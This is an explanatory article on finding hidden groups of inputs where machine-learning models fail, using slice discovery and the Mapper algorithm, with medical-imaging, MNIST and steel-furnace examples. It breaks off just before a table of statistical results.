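# Finding hidden groups of inputs where a model fails, with Mapper and slice discovery

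## What is a hidden failing group, and why does the average miss it?

Slice discovery is the search for groups of inputs on which a machine-learning model fails unusually often, when nobody has marked those groups in advance. It is needed because developers grade a model by running it on examples with known answers and reporting a single figure, such as 97% accuracy. That figure can be correct even when the model gets one kind of photograph, patient or sentence wrong almost half the time. Some methods search directly for coherent groups of errors. Another method, Mapper, turns the data into a graph of overlapping clusters, where an analyst can look for regions in which errors are concentrated.

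A slice is a set of inputs that share an attribute a person could name, such as photographs of vintage cars or chest X-rays without a drain. Slices overlap, since one X-ray can show an elderly patient, a pacemaker and no drain. An error slice is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on the data as a whole. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, write the condition as an inequality:

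E[ℓ | S = 1] > E[ℓ] + ε

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows with how wrong a prediction is. E stands for the average, S = 1 marks the inputs inside the slice, and ε is a margin the analyst chooses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both averages are error rates. They have to be computed on examples outside the training set, because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, and we can learn little from its few mistakes there about how it will fail on new inputs.

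*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's performance on a slice with its performance on the rest of the data, rather than on the whole dataset. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, its gap to the overall average is (1 − p) times its gap to the rest, so the two comparisons give nearly the same result for small slices. It matters more how large a gap counts as failure, and that has to be decided by judgment. *Domino* uses ten percentage points of accuracy for its benchmark, but the tolerable gap depends on where the model will run. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients. Such a model probably shouldn't be used in a children's hospital.

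The requirement that a person could name the attribute matters because, without it, anyone could collect a model's mistakes into a set with 100% error and call it a failing group. That set would satisfy the inequality but be useless for predicting which new inputs the model will get wrong.

### The arithmetic of the average

Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, and 200 of them, or 2%, form a slice. The model gets 40% of the slice wrong and 2% of everything else. That makes 80 mistakes inside the slice and 196 outside it, or 276 in all, so overall accuracy is 97.24%. If an engineer then reduces the slice's error rate to 2%, its 80 mistakes fall to 4, the total falls to 200, and accuracy rises to 98%.

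So a slice on which the model failed two times in five raised the overall error rate by 0.76 of a percentage point. In general, this effect is the slice's share of the data multiplied by the gap between its error rate and that of the other inputs, here 0.02 × 38 points. A second engineer who never noticed the slice could report the same improvement by cutting the error rate on the other 9,800 inputs from 2% to about 1.2%. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, the slice would contain 20 examples and add fewer than eight mistakes, which is not far above the ordinary variation between random test sets.

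### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced the medical term for this problem, hidden stratification, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It means that a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets on which the model may perform very differently. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. If the test set has only the broad label, the largest subsets mostly determine the score.

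Their best-known case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The team took an existing neural network for CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and a radiologist looked through its mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which test cases had drains, and the team scored the network on the two groups separately.

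| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs that the model detects, specificity is the share of other X-rays that it correctly labels negative, and positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct. Four in five of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the AUC of 0.87 mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network performed worst on patients with untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

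Newer models still have this problem. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) froze eight large pretrained image models and trained a simple classifier on top of each. The best one caught 96.7% of small collapsed lungs with a chest tube, but all eight did no better than guessing when there was no tube. Retraining the whole model helped some of them, but the best figure Li and colleagues highlight for cases without a tube was only 72%.

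The gap varies a good deal between studies. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) found lower scores without drains in five of six models trained on images paired with text. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) retested one of those five with trained classifiers and found a small gap, from an AUC of 0.840 with drains to 0.812 without. Both teams relied on software to label drains in the X-rays without a collapsed lung. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves, they found drains in three that the software had marked "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate the software's error rate, but these mistakes make the gaps in both studies uncertain.

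*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports a counterexample, a commercial model trained on 124 labelled findings, including drains. The model reached an AUC of 0.981 on simple collapsed lungs and did no worse on those without a drain. Several of the team worked for the manufacturer, and the test images came from the same population as the training images, but Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author. Performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only attribute in the test without its own training label. This fits the idea that labelling an attribute during training protects against hidden stratification, but does not prove it, since a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

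### Three usual causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues, after surveying published error slices, sorted them into three types: rare subclasses, misleading correlations and wrong labels concentrated in one subclass.

Rarity lowers a model's accuracy on a slice because training usually reduces the average loss, and a slice with 2% of the examples has only 2% of the weight in that average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. They removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data and trained a network to predict only the broad classes. Accuracy on the broad class of marine mammals fell from 69% to 65%, while accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. Hospital data showed the same pattern when a hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made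 up 13% of the cases.

A misleading correlation arises when a feature usually appears with the right answer but isn't part of it. In the data that Li, Dapamede and colleagues used, a chest tube appeared in 77% of the small collapsed lungs and 11% of the X-rays with no collapsed lung. A model can score well on such data by detecting tubes. The error slice then consists of the examples where the feature and the answer disagree. The model misses collapsed lungs that have no tube and raises false alarms on X-rays that show a tube but no collapsed lung.

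Labels can also be wrong far more often in one subclass than elsewhere. The annotators may lack the relevant expertise, or an automatic labelling rule may fail on images from one type of scanner. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave a quarter of the mountain photographs in CIFAR-100 a random wrong label, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 on the broad class. They also examined MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Of the images in which a reviewing radiologist saw degenerative joint disease, only 60% had originally been labelled "abnormal". A network trained on the original labels reached an AUC of 0.76 on that subclass, against 0.91 overall. Part of this gap may instead arise because degenerative change is hard to see. The same network reached an AUC of 0.98 on metal implants, the rarest of the three subclasses examined, which shows that a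 feature's visibility can matter more than its frequency.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

The obvious check is to split the test results by every recorded attribute, such as age, sex, scanner and hospital. This works when the attribute that matters was recorded, and there are systematic ways to search recorded attributes. But that attribute is often missing. For example, most X-ray collections have no column for drains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that hospitals running a model may also lack patient demographics, consistent device records or any rating of image quality. Published evidence on approved products is also limited. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in which fewer than 4% reported race or ethnicity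 and fewer than 19% reported results by age.

A partial record can also mislead. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and made each mark more common among patients with enlarged hearts. An auditor who knew about the lines but not the tags would find a performance gap by splitting the results by the lines, but would miss a much larger gap caused by the tags.

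Their 2026 study used 223,228 real chest X-rays with unusually full records. A detector of enlarged hearts had accuracies between 0.80 and 0.94 across 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, and between 0.61 and 0.92 across 15 groups that an algorithm formed without those attributes. However, the algorithm used the detector's own predictions as one of its inputs, and the group at 0.61 consists almost entirely of X-rays that the detector had called positive, including nearly all of the group's normal-sized hearts. That group therefore reflects the detector's predictions more than any attribute of the patients. Two other groups, at 0.76 and 0.77, are also below every group defined by recorded attributes, although the margin of error on the 0.76 is six percentage points. Pacemakers were a distinguishing feature of the 0.76 group, and the team knew about the pacemakers only because another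 project had annotated 200 of the test images.

### Embeddings and clusters

When no recorded attribute identifies a group, an algorithm needs another way to tell which inputs are alike. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because shifting a picture slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel. Algorithms usually compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. A neural network, either the model under test or a separate, general-purpose one, produces the list as a by-product of its training. The eight models that Li, Dapamede and colleagues compared turn an X-ray into between 512 and 1,536 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

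An embedding space has too many dimensions to view directly, and projecting it onto two loses a lot of information. Sourget and colleagues plotted X-ray embeddings in two dimensions and saw no separation between men and women, but a small neural network trained on the full embeddings distinguished them with an AUC of at least 0.86 for all six models. An embedding may also lack the relevant information altogether. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training makes networks insensitive to nuisances such as sensor noise, so an embedding can suppress the irregularity that causes a failure. They instead grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. A classifier's performance varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same size and label mix, in some cases nearly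 twice as much.

Clustering divides points into groups whose members lie near one another. The simplest common method, k-means, starts with a number of groups, k, that the analyst picks. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Suppose the points are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 on a line, and the centres start at 1 and 2. The first round puts 1 in one group and the other four points in the second, which moves the second centre to 6.5. The points 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first centre, so they join its group. The centres settle at 2 and 10.5, and the final groups are 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, as a person would have drawn them. But k-means returns k groups even when the data contain none, and it assigns every point wholly to one group.

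A Gaussian mixture relaxes that last rule. It treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points, and gives each point a probability of belonging to each cloud:

P(cloud j | z) = πⱼNⱼ(z) / Σₖ πₖNₖ(z)

Here z is the point, πⱼ is the share of the data in cloud j, and Nⱼ(z) is the density of that cloud at z. If two clouds are equally dense at a point but one holds 90% of the data, the point belongs to the larger one with probability 0.9. As in k-means, fitting alternates between two steps, computing these probabilities and re-estimating the clouds from them.

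Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran plain k-means on the collapsed-lung cases, using the network's internal features as the embedding. They tried two to five clusters and picked out a pair with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so the algorithm had largely separated cases with drains from cases without them, despite having no information about drains. The same procedure failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease 12% and 8%, so a radiologist comparing the clusters would have noticed almost no difference.

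## How does Mapper turn data into a graph, and how far can the graph be trusted?

Mapper joins overlapping clusters into a graph that shows which groups border each other, whereas K-means and Gaussian mixtures return only a list of groups. Singh, Memoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced the algorithm in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*. Mapper belongs to topological data analysis, the study of data through its connected pieces, branches and loops. It uses partial clustering, which means sorting the data by some quantity and then clustering one overlapping portion at a time.

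### The four steps

1. Choose a filter, a function that gives each input a number. It might be the local density of the data, the distance from an input to the farthest other input, or a model's prediction error.
2. Choose a cover, a set of overlapping intervals that together span the filter's range. The analyst sets how long they are and how far they overlap.
3. Take the inputs whose filter values fall in one interval and cluster them by their full embeddings, then do the same for every other interval. Any clustering algorithm will do. Much of the theory uses a simple one, which links all points within a chosen distance of each other and treats each chain of linked points as a cluster.
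4. Draw a node for every cluster, and an edge between any two clusters that share at least one input.

Clusters from the same interval share no inputs, so every edge depends on at least one input whose filter value lies where two intervals overlap.

Suppose seven points lie at positions 0 to 6 on a line, with filter values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The two intervals run from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1, and the algorithm links points less than 1.5 apart. The lower interval contains points 2, 3 and 4, each one unit from the next, so they form a single cluster. The upper interval contains every point except 3. Points 2 and 4 are two units apart, too far to link, so the upper interval has two clusters, one with points 0, 1 and 2 and the other with points 4, 5 and 6. The middle cluster shares point 2 with the left cluster and point 4 with the right one. These shared points connect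 the three clusters in a path, with low filter values in the middle node and high values in the two end nodes.

Small changes to the settings give quite different graphs:

| Settings | Clusters, by position | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0, 1, 2; 2, 3, 4; 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| Linking distance of 2.5 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6; 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Linking distance of 0.5 | Nine single points, with 2 and 4 each appearing twice | 2 |
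| No overlap: 0 to 0.5, and above 0.5 to 1 | 0, 1; 2, 3, 4; 5, 6 | 0 |
| Narrow overlap: 0 to 0.6, and 0.55 to 1 | 0, 1; 2, 3, 4; 5, 6 | 0 |

At a linking distance of 2.5, points 2 and 4 link directly, and the two high-valued ends merge into one node. An analyst who saw only this graph would have no reason to suspect two ends. Without overlap, no point can belong to two clusters, so the edges disappear.

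The failure with the narrow overlap is less obvious. The intervals still overlap between 0.55 and 0.6, but no point has a filter value in that range, even though points 1 and 2 are linked and have values on either side of it. *Topological Data Analysis of Single-cell Hi-C Contact Maps* (2018) warns that such errors can make the graph badly wrong even when the links between points describe the underlying shape well, because the algorithm tests for an overlap by looking for shared data points.

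### The shape behind the points

The theory judges a Mapper graph by comparing it with a Reeb graph. It assumes that the data come from a continuous shape and that the filter has a value at every point on it. For each filter value, the points with that value form one or more connected pieces, and the Reeb graph shrinks each piece to a single point. For an upright ring with height as the filter, there are two points at every height except the very top and bottom, where there is one, so the Reeb graph is a loop. *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper* (Carrière and Oudot, 2015) describes the Mapper graph as a pixelated version of the Reeb graph, with the cover setting the resolution.

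The original justification for reading shape from overlapping clusters is the nerve lemma. The nerve of a collection of sets has a vertex for each set, an edge for each pair that overlap, a filled triangle for each three that all overlap in one place, and so on. Tao and Ge (2024), in *A distribution-guided Mapper algorithm*, state that the nerve has the same pieces, loops and cavities as the space the sets cover if each set, and each non-empty intersection of sets, is contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. A disc is contractible, but a ring and a pair of separate discs are not. A cover that meets this condition is called a good cover.

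Two overlapping horizontal bands divide the upright ring into an upper and a lower arc, which overlap on the left and on the right. Because the intersection has two pieces, the cover isn't good, and Mapper returns two nodes and one edge, losing the loop. With three bands, the middle one contains two separate arcs, each of which overlaps the top arc once and the bottom arc once. This cover is good, and the graph is a loop of four nodes. Carrière and Oudot also study a variant, MultiNerve Mapper, that draws one edge for each separate piece of an intersection and so recovers the loop from two bands. Any branch or loop this variant misses spans no more of the filter's range than the longest interval does. Ordinary Mapper can miss larger loops, up to the combined span of two overlapping intervals.

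An analyst can seldom check for a good cover on real data, because the condition concerns the continuous shape and the analyst has only a finite sample from it. Whether the points fill a disc or surround a hole depends on the distance within which two points count as neighbours, which is one of the settings in doubt. Clustering makes each set connected at the chosen distance, but a set may still have a hole in it, and two sets may still meet in several places. Some filters rule out a good cover even when the shape is known exactly. If height is the filter on a sphere, the overlaps between bands are rings, so no number of bands gives a good cover. Mapper returns a path, which is the correct Reeb graph but does not show the sphere's cavity. The statistical theory of Mapper therefore compares its output with the Reeb graph, not with the full shape.

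### Flares and loops

Analysts look mainly for flares and loops in a Mapper graph. A flare is an arm that leaves the main body of the graph and stops, like each end of the seven-point path. A loop is a chain of nodes that returns to where it started.

Flares suggest subpopulations because their members resemble one another, have unusual filter values, and have no direct connection to the other arms. Sorting the seven points by filter value alone would put 0, 1, 5 and 6 in one high-valued group, but the graph separates them into two groups that lie in different parts of the data. If the filter measured how ill each patient was, the two groups might be two forms of severe disease. Analysts have proposed subtypes of breast cancer and diabetes in this way. Lum, Singh and colleagues (2013) reported in *Extracting insights from the shape of complex data using topology* that the approach often finds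 subgroups that traditional methods miss.

A loop in the graph means that two routes through the data connect the same regions, or that the data vary in a cycle. In *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017) recovered a loop from 72 photographs of a duck, each taken from a different angle. The photographs form a loop because a full turn of the duck leads back to the first picture.

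Partitioning the seven points into {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} would give the same ends and middle as the graph, but wouldn't record that both ends connect to the middle and not to each other. Babus and Nasrin (2026) note in *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* that, in general, statistics computed within each cluster don't reveal how the clusters connect. The connections matter when a natural group is long or curved. K-means may cut such a group into pieces that look unrelated, while a Mapper graph can keep them connected.

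But the analyst still has to decide where a flare begins and how long an arm must be to count as one, and then work out what its members have in common. Carrière and colleagues describe the usual next step, which is to test each recorded feature for a difference between the flare and the rest of the data, for instance with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. These tests can suggest what the flare consists of, but they can't show that it is real, because the analyst used the same data to find it.

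The analyst also has to choose the filter, the intervals, their overlap, the distance measure and the clustering method. Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli (2025) reviewed 89 articles in *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique*. The most common filter was principal component analysis, which scores inputs along the directions in which the data vary most. Their table lists no filter for more than 20 of the articles, either because the filter was unstated or because the setting did not apply.

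### How unstable is the graph?

Mapper's inventors called the method rather ad hoc and asked for a formal way to control its choices, according to *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues, 2019). Tao and Ge illustrate the difficulty by running Mapper twice on points that form two separate circles, using 12 intervals each time and changing only the overlap. At an overlap of 0.1 the graph had a good structure, but at 0.01 one of the circles broke into pieces.

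The silhouette coefficient, a common measure of cluster quality, was higher for the broken graph (0.283) than for the other (0.246). The coefficient is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. Mapper makes neighbouring clusters overlap on purpose, so an analyst who tunes it for a high silhouette can destroy the connections that distinguish it from ordinary clustering.

Making the intervals shorter doesn't solve the problem either. Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, describe how making the cover finer can quickly fill a graph with false loops, even when the underlying shape is simple. This can happen because shorter intervals contain fewer points. A chance gap may split the points in one interval into two clusters, and if both connect to the clusters in the intervals above and below, they form a loop.

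In principle, Mapper can produce very different graphs from the same data. In *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data*, Belton and Schnider (2026) prove that it can turn any set of points in the plane in general position into any tree (a connected graph without loops) with no more nodes than there are points. The filter is each point's height, and the proof shows that the tree results for some choice of two intervals and some clustering. In this clustering, the points in each cluster can be joined by straight lines so that lines from different clusters don't cross, a rule that standard methods such as single linkage also obey.

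This proof is a worst case. It puts every point in both intervals and designs the clusters around the desired tree, which no standard clustering program would do. Still, it means a branching graph is not evidence about the data if the analyst was free to adjust the clustering until branches appeared. The graph can be evidence only if something limits that freedom, such as a fixed rule for choosing the settings.

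### What the theorems guarantee

Carrière and Oudot studied how small changes to the filter affect the graph. They summarize each graph by listing its branches and loops, with the filter values where each one starts and ends. By their stability theorem, if two filters on the same shape differ by at most some amount everywhere, the two lists differ by at most the same amount, on a scale adjusted for the cover. A small change can therefore remove a feature that the cover only just reveals, but not one that is far above the threshold for being revealed on this scale.

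The theorem assumes the analyst knows the whole continuous shape, not just a sample. The filter must be continuous and well behaved, with finitely many values at which the structure changes. The cover must stay fixed, with no more than two intervals overlapping at any point. The lists also leave out how the features attach to one another, so differently arranged graphs can have the same list.

Even under these assumptions, an arbitrarily small change in the filter can add branches to the graph. The new branches span a very small range of filter values, but they appear as nodes in a drawing of the graph, like any other branch. Loops are more stable, since none appear or disappear when the change is smaller than a calculable size. Carrière and Oudot derive a practical rule from this, which is that small overlaps reveal more of the true features, while large overlaps protect better against false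 loops.

Carrière, Michel and Oudot extended the theory to finite samples. Write r for the length of the intervals, δ for the linking distance, and ω(δ) for a bound on how much the filter can change between two places no more than δ apart. Their main inequality is

d(Reeb graph, Mapper graph) ≤ r + 2ω(δ)

The distance d comes from pairing the branches and loops of the two graphs. A pair costs as much as its start or end point has to move, an unpaired feature costs half its span, and d is the largest of these costs under the best pairing. Beyond a smooth underlying shape with no noise around it, the inequality needs three conditions:

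- The linking distance is small compared with how sharply the shape curves and how closely it folds back towards itself.
- Any two linked points differ in filter value by less than the width of the overlap between intervals.
- The linking distance is at least four times the largest gap in the sample, measured from any place on the shape to its nearest data point.

Only the second can be checked from the data alone. It rules out the failure in the last row of the table above, where a link crossed an overlap that contained no points. It also rules out a filter that records only whether a model was right or wrong, because neighbouring inputs can then differ by the filter's entire range.

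The seven points fail these conditions even though their graph is correct. The largest gap on the line is half a unit, so the third condition requires a linking distance of at least 2, which would merge the two ends. The bound would be too loose in any case. The second arm of the Reeb graph spans 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, so a graph without it is only 0.4 away from the truth, and intervals of length 0.6 already allow a larger error than that. If the intervals overlapped by 40% and the filter changed steadily between the given values, an analyst would need about 56 evenly spaced points before the inequality guaranteed a second arm. (Strictly, the theorem covers shapes without end points, so this is only a rough guide.)

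The same theory gives an automatic way to choose the settings. The analyst draws a random subsample, just under 1,100 points out of 10,000 for example, and sets δ to the largest distance from any point in the full data set to its nearest point in the subsample. The interval length is the largest difference in filter value between linked points, divided by the overlap fraction. Carrière and colleagues prove that, as the full data set grows, no other method can approach the Reeb graph at a substantially faster rate in the worst case.

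This result assumes independent samples and a distribution that doesn't become too thin anywhere on the shape. Even the best possible convergence rate is slow in high dimensions. For a filter that changes at a limited rate, the error falls roughly as n^(−1/b), where n is the number of points and b is approximately the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Halving the error takes about four times as many points in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. A single outlier can also inflate δ.

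Carrière and colleagues also attach confidence regions to individual branches and loops. Regions derived directly from their theorem are very conservative, and for a standard test surface they were still very large with 10 million points. In practice, Carrière and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data, rebuilds the graph from each one and measures how much it changes. A feature passes if its confidence region excludes a span of zero.

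In a bootstrap test with 100 resamples and 85% confidence, two flares passed in a set of 145 people from a diabetes study. The loop in the duck photographs failed because 72 pictures were too few, even though the duck had turned in a circle, so a real feature can fail this test. A pass depends on the bootstrap being valid for Mapper, which Carrière and colleagues did not prove, and 85% is a lower standard than the 95% common in science.

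### Measured instability and fitted covers

Belchí and colleagues drop the assumption of a smooth shape and measure instability directly. For ordinary clustering, instability is the average disagreement between the clusterings of two samples from the same source, taken over many such pairs. Each clustering is extended to the whole space by giving every location the label of its nearest sampled point. The disagreement is the share of points whose labels differ after the two sets of labels have been matched as well as possible. Belchí and colleagues generalise this measure to the whole Mapper output, including cluster sizes, and compute it across a range of settings. Instability tended to be high where the structure of the graph was changing, so they recommend settings at which instability reaches a local minimum.

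The points still have to come from one probability distribution, and the theory assumes that each clustering problem has a single best solution. A low score means that the graph would probably look similar on new data, but the graph could still be wrong. For example, using one interval with one cluster always produces a single node, whatever the data look like.

Other researchers fit the cover to the data. Tao and Ge's D-Mapper fits a Gaussian mixture to the filter values and turns each bell-shaped component into an interval, cutting off a small share α of its probability. The intervals can therefore vary in length across the range. The analyst still has to choose the number of components and α. In one of Tao and Ge's illustrations, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 opened a gap between two intervals. They give a procedure for finding the largest α that keeps neighbouring intervals overlapping.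 D-Mapper outperformed the standard algorithm in their simulations, but it may not do so on other datasets. *Improving Mapper’s Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024) similarly varies the resolution with the density of the filter values.

*GK-Mapper* (2026) uses a fuzzy cover, in which points belong to clusters to varying degrees, and proves that the graph's structure stays the same under adjustments within a computable radius. An analyst can use this local guarantee to check that a small adjustment would not have changed the graph, but the guarantee doesn't establish that the graph matches the shape of the data.

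Sen and colleagues compared several versions of Mapper on stability, cluster quality, and how well the graph preserves the data's known shape. The versions included Ball Mapper, which replaces the filter and intervals with balls of a fixed radius around selected points, and ensemble methods, which combine many graphs built with different settings or subsamples. No version was best on all three criteria, and improving one often made another worse. They could test shape preservation on only two artificial datasets, a noisy circle and a rolled-up sheet with a hole, because the true shape of their third dataset, of handwritten digits, is unknown.

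## What happens when Mapper is pointed at a model's errors?

An analyst can use Mapper to search for failures by choosing the model's error as a filter. Inputs with similar errors then fall into the same interval, and the clustering step separates them by kind. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson proposed this method in *Fibres of Failure* (2018), and Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues added a second experiment in *Fibers of Failure* (2020). In topology, a fibre is the set of all inputs for which a function has the same value. Here, the function gives the size of the model's error.

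### From errors to failure modes

The analyst first has to find the failure modes, which are tightly connected regions of the graph where the error is large and nearly constant. They can pick out a flare by eye or run a community-detection algorithm, which divides a graph into parts with many edges inside them and few between them. Carlsson and colleagues used commercial software that also accounts for the error, treating an edge as strong if its two nodes have similar average errors and as weak otherwise, so the divisions tend to fall where the error changes.

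This adjustment is needed because the filter limits how much errors vary only within a node. According to the 2018 paper, an error filter guarantees groups whose members have similar errors. That is true of a single node, whose members all come from one interval. But a connected region can contain many nodes, and their overlapping intervals can together range from the largest errors to no error.

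The analyst can then use the failure modes to correct the model's predictions. For each failure mode, they train a simple classifier to recognise new inputs that resemble its members. When a classifier recognises an input, the system replaces the model's answer with the right answer for that failure mode. If the model predicts a number, the system instead subtracts the failure mode's average error from the prediction. This subtraction helps only if the errors are mostly in the same direction. If the model overestimates half of the members and underestimates the other half, the average error is close to zero, and subtracting it doesn't help or makes some predictions worse.

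The other use is inspection, in which the analyst looks for features that distinguish a failure mode from the rest of the data and uses them to decide how to change the model.

### Noisy digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Carlsson and colleagues trained an image network on 60,000 clean digits, and it classified 99.05% of 10,000 clean test digits correctly. They then made a noisy copy of every test digit by flipping 25% of its pixels at random, and accuracy fell to 40.45% on the noisy copies.

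They shuffled the clean and noisy test images together and divided the 20,000 into five parts. Each of five runs built a graph from four parts, or 16,000 images, and held back the fifth for testing. To measure which images were alike, Mapper compared 9,472 of the network's internal activations. It used four filters:

- the position of the image along the direction in which the activations vary most
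- the probability that the network gave to the digit it predicted
- the probability that it gave to the true digit, which served as the measure of error
- the true digit itself

With several filters, the cover consists of overlapping boxes instead of intervals. Including the true digit as a filter separates noisy 5s from noisy 8s, so each failure mode has one correct label that the correction can assign.

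A group counted as a failure mode if it had at least 15 images and the network classified less than 99.05% of them correctly. Four of the five runs produced 41 failure modes each, and the fifth produced 37. On average, the failure modes in a run together contained 4,937 images, only about ten of them clean, and covered roughly 62% of the noisy images in the graph.

The experiment tested whether the graph divides a known failure into useful parts, not whether Mapper can find a hidden slice. The team had added the noise and recorded which images had it, so splitting the results by that record would have revealed the problem at once.

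They tried three simple classifiers for the correction. The 2020 paper reports only logistic regression, and the 2018 paper gives all three:

| Test images | Network alone | With logistic regression | With linear SVM | With naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out folds, clean and noisy (4,000 each) | 69.40% | 75.45% | 75.83% | 73.33% |
| Newly corrupted digits (10,000) | 41.14% | 59.57% | 60.47% | 48.34% |

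With logistic regression, accuracy rose by 6.05 points on the held-out folds and by 18.43 on the newly corrupted digits. The gap between these gains is smaller than it looks because about half the images in the folds are clean, and the network already classified nearly all of those correctly. The correction hardly affected them, so almost the whole gain came from the noisy half, which works out to about 12 points on noisy images alone.

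That still leaves about six points to explain, and at least part of this extra gain probably comes from reusing digits. The team made the newly corrupted images by adding fresh noise to the same 10,000 test digits. Most of those digits had already appeared, with different noise, among the images used to build the graph and train the classifiers. The new images weren't easier, since the network alone did about as well on them as on the first noisy set.

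The 12-point figure is a better guide to unfamiliar handwriting, but it may also be too high. Because the team shuffled the images before dividing them, the clean original of a held-out noisy digit was usually in the graph. They also chose the logistic regression's main setting from seven candidates based on results on the held-out folds.

Carlsson and colleagues compared their correction only with the uncorrected network, so neither figure shows how much Mapper contributed. The correction classifiers were trained on about 8,000 labelled noisy images, whereas the network had trained only on clean ones. An ordinary classifier trained on the same activations and labels might have gained as much without any graph.

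The inspection compared three failure modes among noisy 5s with a group of 5s that the network read correctly, and searched for the activations that differed most. In all three failure modes, the network most often predicted 8. Units that normally respond to 5s were often inactive. One of them was inactive for 61%, 92% and 84% of the images in the three failure modes, respectively. Units that respond to 8s were active, and the pixels that most influenced them were often specks of noise that closed the open loops of a 5.

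This plausibly explains why the network misread the digits, but the explanation is much the same for all three failure modes. In one, the network gave some probability to 5, while in the others it leaned more towards 2 and 3. The team drew four groups from the 5s, which formed two connected pieces of the graph. So the count of about 40 failure modes partly reflects how finely the algorithm divided the graph, and doesn't mean that the network had 40 separate faults.

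### A steel furnace

The second experiment used records from a Swedish steel mill that melts metal in an electric arc furnace. A small neural network predicted how much electrical energy each heat, or batch of steel, would consume. Carlsson and colleagues built the graph from 9,533 heats, with the network's error and the true energy consumption among the filters, and tested the correction on the next 2,384 heats. Testing on later heats is realistic, because a mill can only use the model on future production. But they built the graph from the heats used to train the network, so it may not represent the network's errors on new ones.

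The graph had 88 groups of at least 15 heats, which together contained 82% of the data. These groups cover most of production, including heats that the network predicted well, so they can't all be failures.

The correction reduced the standard deviation of the error from 1,988 to 1,867 kWh per heat. The corrected predictions explained 56% of the variation in energy use, up from 50%. The team judged the improvement of 121 kWh too small to matter in practice, since leaving out about 300 kg of scrap would have a similar effect and the mill's scales may not weigh scrap that precisely. The average error worsened slightly, from −70 to −81 kWh, and the largest overestimate grew from 6,520 to 7,123 kWh. As with the digits, the team chose the classifier's setting by its results on the test data, so even this small gain may be overstated.

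Inspection was more informative. The team selected four large groups with extreme average errors. The network overestimated the energy use of two of them, with 165 and 213 heats, by an average of 2,160 and 2,350 kWh. It underestimated the other two, with 202 and 355 heats, by 2,740 and 2,970 kWh. To find out what distinguished these groups, the team computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for every recorded variable:

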